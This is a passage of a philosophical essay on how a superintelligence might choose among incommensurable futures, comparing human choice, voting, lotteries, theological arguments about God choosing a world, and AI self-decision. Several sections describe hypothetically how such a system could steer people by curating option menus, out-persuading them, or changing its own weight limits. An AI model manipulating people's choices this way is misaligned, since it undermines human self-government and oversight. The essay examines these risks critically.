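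The guarantee also covers only the listed objectives and depends on knowing how large the errors could be. It wouldn't have stopped the optimizer from sacrificing cultural variety, because the optimizer's scores for welfare and self-government were all correct.

The reply works best if people treat dominance as a reason to ask questions before they discard a future. If C beats E on both scores, someone who still prefers E can say why. If the reason is E's cultural variety, they have found an objective that belonged on the list. If nobody can give a reason, people can drop E with more confidence.

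## Who should make the final choice: people, chance or the superintelligence?

In engineering, people outside the algorithm make the final choice, and the software works for them. A council has the authority to decide how to run its reservoir, and a delivery company has the authority to decide what it wants from its couriers. Nobody has that kind of authority over the whole future, and a superintelligence may not work for anyone.

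Suppose a superintelligence can bring about any of the five futures, and the admissible weights on welfare run from 0.45 to 0.65. As we saw, that range leaves A, B and C. People could choose among the three or draw lots, or the superintelligence could decide alone. It may also be possible to avoid picking just one.

### Handing the choice to people

Designers often try to keep "a human in the loop", requiring human input at some point in a machine's work. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, describes several existing versions. A person may have to launch an autonomous weapon, or may be able to call off its attack. A learning system may observe people to work out what they want, or people may enter the weights themselves. Chang proposes that machines should recognise when two options are on a par and let people choose between them. Wang quotes her as saying that the machine "should halt its processing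 and await human input".

Elicitation is normally meant to discover a preference that people already have, but Chang thinks that in a hard choice people can create one. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 talk in which Chang said that people facing such choices either commit or drift. If someone drifts into a relationship with Harry, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick, whereas committing to Harry makes him the best person for them to spend their life with. A machine might correctly predict that commitment, but it can't make it for them.

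In the same way, people who can't rank A and C might commit to running their own affairs, which would make C better for them. They could instead commit to a life of plenty, which would make A better. On Chang's view, neither outcome is the right answer before they commit.

Letting a machine pick may do harm even if neither option is better. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. The choices may all be reasonable, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. I find this convincing for careers and marriages, but less so for whole futures, because anyone who loses a vote also has to live in a future that other people chose. Still, losing a vote is better than having a machine impose C without one, especially if people value self-government.

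So far the proposal exists only on a small scale. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang, that uses simplified "toy" models. In one application, recruitment, the system would alert the hiring committee when two candidates are on a par, and the committee's answer would also shape how the algorithm works in future. The team is also prototyping an app to help people with their own hard choices. These projects are far from a superintelligence choosing among futures. According to Cheng, Chang even argued that AI which handles values properly would have to be "small", with separate systems for distinct kinds of normative problem.

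Stopping to ask also takes time. Wang points out that a self-driving car may face many hard choices on a single journey, and handing them all to the driver would be dangerous as well as pointless. He suspects the same is true of trading, healthcare and military systems. (Chang is involved in an early project with senior American and British military leaders, on algorithms that would recognise commanders' hard choices in war games and in the field.)

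People could take years to choose among A, B and C, so speed matters less for that decision. But a machine that then ran the chosen future would face smaller hard choices all the time. One option is to settle the trade-off once and let a formula make the later choices, as in the liver policies. But the formula applies one exact weight even to pairs of patients that a doctor would find impossible to rank, so it removes the hard choices that Chang wants people to face.

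### When people disagree

One person can commit to Harry, but billions of people won't all commit to the same future. For example, three groups of equal size might value the futures differently.

| Group | How it values the futures | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighted sum, 0.65 on welfare | A, B, C |
| 2 | Self-government times welfare above 3 | B, C, A |
| 3 | Weighted sum, 0.52 on welfare | C, A, B |

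A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it means that every future would lose a vote against one of the others. If people vote on two futures first and then put the winner against the third, the order determines the result. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B. (This assumes that everyone votes for the future they prefer at each stage.)

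A vote can still give people a reason to accept the result. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, a paper on sharing scarce health resources, argues that reasons based on the decision process can break ties between incommensurable options. If we applied this to our futures, the weights would eliminate D and E, and a fair procedure would choose among the rest. If C won, people would have a reason to choose it even though the vote didn't show that C was better.

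But people first have to agree on the procedure, and here three voting orders that look equally fair give three different winners. The people who will be born into the chosen future can't vote, although they have the most at stake.

### Who writes the menu?

Even when one person with firm preferences makes the choice, the result depends on whoever tells them what the options are. Someone from the third group, who values the futures by a weighted sum with a weight of 0.52 on welfare, chooses C when given all five futures. But whoever presents the options can get them to choose any other future on the front by leaving some out.

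| Menu | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | C | 5.92 |
| A, B, D | A | 5.68 |
| B, D, E | B | 5.56 |
| D, E | D | 5.32 |

A superintelligence that selects which futures a person sees could steer their choice without lying about any of them, even if the person answers sincerely each time. It could have this power without intending to use it, because it might find a million undominated futures and would have to cut them to a handful before anyone could compare them. People could ask several independent systems to look for good futures that the first one left out. That would catch some omissions, though not if all the systems shared a blind spot.

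Under Chang's proposal, the machine also decides which choices people get to make, because it stops only when it recognises a hard choice. In the earlier example, raising the upper limit on the weights from 0.53 to 0.55 can turn an outright win for C into a hard choice. A change that few people would notice could therefore determine whether there is a vote.

### Can people keep their own view?

Even a complete menu needs some explanation, and the system that explains it may be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for the stance, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically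 lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

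All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. They were coached in two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Among people who had initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

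Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

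These results don't show that an AI system would distort people's answers whenever it asked for their preferences. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade people, whereas an elicitation system would be instructed to find out what they think. People also heard only one side, so we can't tell what would happen if they talked to advocates of both A and C. And changing someone's mind isn't always a distortion. The researchers prompted the AI to persuade by providing information, and someone who learns something true about life in A may have good reason to reconsider.

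But the study does show that a system with a reason to influence people's answers could do so more effectively than trained people could. The danger may be greatest for people who can't choose, because a system rewarded for getting clear answers has a reason to talk them into a choice. The AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), and nobody would know much about life in A or C.

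Forcing the system to write short, slow replies would help only partly. In these experiments, doing so reduced its persuasive effect from about 14 points to about 10, so it was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

### Leaving it to chance

Nobody can change the result of a lottery by persuasion. Wang adds that choosing at random is fast, takes few resources, and may be fairer than the alternatives. If our three groups each favour a different future, an even lottery gives each group a one-in-three chance of getting the future it favours.

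Chang thinks that whether we may toss a coin depends on why the options are unranked. In her view, a coin toss is fine if we don't know which option is better, if the options can't be compared at all, or if "better" is vague. But if the options are on a par, she thinks nothing in how they compare can justify a coin toss, though an outside reason such as saving time might. Her rule therefore permits a lottery between B and C if Broome is right that they are unranked because "better" is vague, but not if Chang is right that they are on a par.

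Wang looks at the stakes instead. He would toss a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but a coin toss seems wrong for Sartre's student, who had to choose between his mother and the war. A choice among futures is surely more like the student's. Wang also observes that randomizing breaks the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which partly releases the agent from responsibility. If a lottery produced A and people came to hate it, nobody would have decided on A, though we could still blame whoever decided to hold the lottery and whoever listed the options.

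That list determines the odds. Suppose the superintelligence adds a version of A at (9.9,1.1). No option on the list beats it at every admissible weight, so it belongs there. An even lottery over the four options now gives a 50% chance of something like A, up from 33%. With 98 slightly different versions of A, plus B and C, the chance would be 98%. We could group similar futures before the draw, but then someone would have to decide which differences are too small to count.

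### How could God choose a world?

Philosophers of religion discuss a version of this problem, which some trace to Leibniz. On a common picture, God surveys all possible worlds and makes one actual because of its value. Kraay (2011), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and God's Choice of a World*, argues that God can't rationally choose between incomparable worlds in this way. His argument relies on comparativism, the view that only a fact about how two options compare in value can justify choosing one over the other. He also assumes that if two worlds are comparable, either one is better or they are equal.

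One of his reasons for thinking that some worlds are incomparable is the small-improvement test. In an example he takes from William Mann, Teresa can either serve the dying poor in Calcutta or become a successful opera singer. Neither life seems better than the other, and one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* wouldn't make the singer's life the better of the two. If the two lives are incomparable, two worlds that differ only in which life she leads may be too.

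Kraay then sorts worlds into hierarchies in which every world is comparable with every other. In our example, A and A+ would belong to one hierarchy, and C and C+ to another. God can reject A because A+ is better, and C because C+ is better. But no comparison justifies choosing A+ over C+, or C+ over A+, so according to comparativism either choice is irrational.

Sen would accept either choice because neither A+ nor C+ is worse than anything available. That is a reason to take one of the two, but Kraay demands a reason to take A+ rather than C+. The disagreement is about whether a rational choice needs such a reason.

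Myron Penner replied to an earlier draft that if God has to choose between incomparable worlds, doing so can't be irrational. Kraay objected that this assumes a perfectly rational chooser of worlds is possible, which is the point in dispute. *Incommensurability, incomparability, and rational world-choice* (2014) also rejects Kraay's conclusion, arguing that failures of comparability would not make it irrational to choose one world to create. Kraay's objection has less force when people are choosing, because nobody claims that we are perfectly rational, and we do have to make choices like Teresa's.

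*Can God Choose a World at Random?* (Kraay, 2008) considers its title question on the simpler assumption that all worlds are comparable. One possibility is that infinitely many worlds tie for best. Lloyd Strickland had argued that God could then pick at random, as people do when they have no reason to prefer one option and practical considerations favour choosing without delay.

Kraay asks which randomizer God would use. There must be many, because adding 1 to the result of any randomizer gives another randomizer. If several are equally good, God has no reason to use one over the others. Choosing among them at random would require another randomizer, and choosing that randomizer would require yet another.

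Strickland suggested using all the available randomizers, if their number is finite, and repeating the process until one world is a clear winner. Kraay objects that it isn't clear how big a lead a clear winner needs, that there may never be one, and that Strickland gives no reason to prefer this method to any other. He concludes that God could defensibly choose at random only if exactly one randomizer were available, which he finds enormously implausible.

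People can stop this regress easily because they don't need a perfect reason for using one pair of dice over another. If they want a reason, they can choose dice that are within reach and hard to rig. Such practical reasons matter much more to people who have to trust the result than to a being with unlimited power.

The analogy also fails because a superintelligence would be in a harder position than God. God is supposed to be perfectly good and to know the value of every world, whereas a superintelligence may have poor forecasts and an incomplete list of objectives. God also has nobody to consult before choosing a world, while a superintelligence would be choosing for people who already exist. It could ask them what they want, and they could object to what it did.

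One part of the analogy does hold, though. Kraay points out that God can't avoid making some world actual, because even creating nothing results in a nearly empty world. A superintelligence also affects the future if it does nothing. If it could have brought about C but doesn't act, people get whatever would have happened without it.

### Letting the superintelligence decide

McCay claims that a system unable to resolve conflicts between incommensurable values isn't fully superintelligent. McCay has a point if the choice is hard only because people know too little. A superintelligence might understand life in A and C far better than we do, and discover that C is better. But if there is no fact about which is better, failing to find one isn't a lack of intelligence, any more than failing to name the largest prime number is.

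Wang distinguishes resolving a hard choice from picking an option. Any machine can pick by randomizing or by applying a single set of weights. To resolve the choice, it would have to start without favoring any option and come to favor one through deliberation that changed its preferences. If Sartre's student had decided to fight after long thought, he would also have decided what kind of person to be. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI system do the same. Some systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but only within learning rules that people designed for human purposes.

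Suppose a superintelligence could deliberate over the range of weights from 0.45 to 0.65 and settle on 0.60. A then scores 6.4, B 5.8 and C 5.6, so the superintelligence prefers A. A copy that deliberated a little differently might settle on 0.50 and prefer C, by 6.0 to 5.5. The student's deliberation carries authority because he was deciding about his own life. It's hard to see why the superintelligence's deliberation should carry the same authority over people who have to live in A.

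Forming a preference would also give the machine some reason to interfere with people's choices. While it has no preference between A and C, it has no reason to interfere if people vote for C. Once it settles on 0.60, it regards a vote for C as a loss of 0.8 points.

Wang acknowledges that a system able to revise its objectives may end up with goals that conflict with ours. He notes that it would only need to adjust them within limits, but thinks limited autonomy may be hard to separate from full autonomy. For example, keeping the weights between 0.45 and 0.65 would stop the system from choosing D, unless it could also change the limits. Wang adds that changing objectives would make a system harder to interpret, and that people may be entitled to decide some trade-offs themselves.

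Wang sees some reason to develop AI systems that can resolve hard choices themselves, for cases where asking people is impractical and a random choice is inappropriate. He thinks a system would have to resolve a choice to be accountable for it, so such systems would also matter if we wanted to hold AI accountable for hard choices. He doesn't conclude whether we should develop them. For a choice among whole futures, I think the case for them is weak, because people have time to decide and the system could wait for them.

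People might also hand over the decision without realising it. Suppose they train the superintelligence to follow a list of principles, such as promoting welfare and self-government, with no rule for resolving conflicts between them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) examines how annotators fill such gaps when they compare a model's possible answers. In one example, a user feels tired. An annotator who prioritises referring people to experts would favour an answer that sends the user to a doctor, while an annotator with other priorities might favour a different answer.

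Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who use discretion when applying abstract principles to particular cases. They measured this discretion in two collections of human judgements about AI answers and concluded that annotators had too much of it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) explains their method, which sorts comparisons by whether the relevant principles agree, conflict or don't settle the matter. Conflicts and unsettled cases made up more of the data than one might expect. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when all the relevant principles agreed.

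Wang notes that a conflict between principles is essentially the same as two options on a Pareto front, so it doesn't have to be a hard choice. But the finding still matters for A and C. If a system learned its priorities from thousands of small judgements like these, the annotators could have influenced which future it would choose without being asked about it. Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", where the process gives a false impression that a system follows ethical principles.

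### Having more than one future

All these difficulties arise from having to choose a single future. Kraay (2010) argues in *Theism, Possible Worlds, and the Multiverse* that God doesn't have to choose a single universe. A possible world, in his sense, includes everything that exists, so it can contain many universes with no contact between them. He thinks God would create every universe whose value is above some threshold, and no others. The result would be the best possible world, since leaving out a worthwhile universe or adding a worthless one would make it worse.

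On this view A and C could both exist, and so could E if it were good enough, even though C dominates E. *In Defense of No Best World* objects that the construction has a deep, hidden incoherence. Kraay also assumes that universes are comparable in value, so he avoids the question of what God should do with a universe that is neither better nor worse than the threshold.

A superintelligence might do something similar on a smaller scale by letting different communities live in different futures. Suppose half the population gives welfare a weight of 0.65 and the other half gives it a weight of 0.45.

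| Arrangement | Score for people with a weight of 0.65 | Score for people with a weight of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in A | 6.85 | 5.05 |
| Everyone in B | 5.95 | 5.35 |
| Everyone in C | 5.40 | 6.20 |
| First group in A, second in C | 6.85 | 6.20 |

If neither group loses anything by living apart, the last arrangement is at least as good for both groups as any single future. Unlike a lottery between A and C, it gives each group the one it wants.

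But living apart would probably have drawbacks, since the communities would have less to share and would need some protection from each other. If it lowered both scores by half a point in each community, the groups would get 6.35 and 5.70. Both would still be better off than in B, but the first group would do better if everyone lived in A, and the second would do better if everyone lived in C. The divided arrangement would then be one more unranked option, and people would still have to choose.

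Unlike Kraay's universes, which can't affect one another, communities on one planet share an atmosphere and could go to war. Someone would have to keep the peace between A and C. If the superintelligence did this, it would have a great deal of power over both. Children born in A wouldn't have chosen it, so they would need a secure right to leave, but people in A would have little power to defend that right.

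### Putting off the choice

People could also delay choosing and first make improvements that don't commit them to any one future. Suppose life today scores (3,3). Moving to (4,4) would be better on both objectives, so supporters of all the futures could welcome it, provided it didn't make their favourite harder to reach. From (4,4), people could later move to B and gain three points of welfare, or to C and gain four points of self-government, without losing anything on the other objective. If they went straight to B, they would have to give up three points of welfare to reach C later.

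In the meantime, people could learn more about what each future would be like, and some of the choices might stop being hard. But B and C are both better than (4,4), so people who stop there to think give up a gain that supporters of either future could have had. Some people who would have enjoyed B or C will die before the decision.

Someone also has to decide which early steps keep the options open. Moving to (4,4) might create industries or habits that make C unlikely, even if it remains technically possible. If people rely on the superintelligence to tell them which steps are safe and when they are ready to choose, it could steer them towards the future it prefers before they vote.
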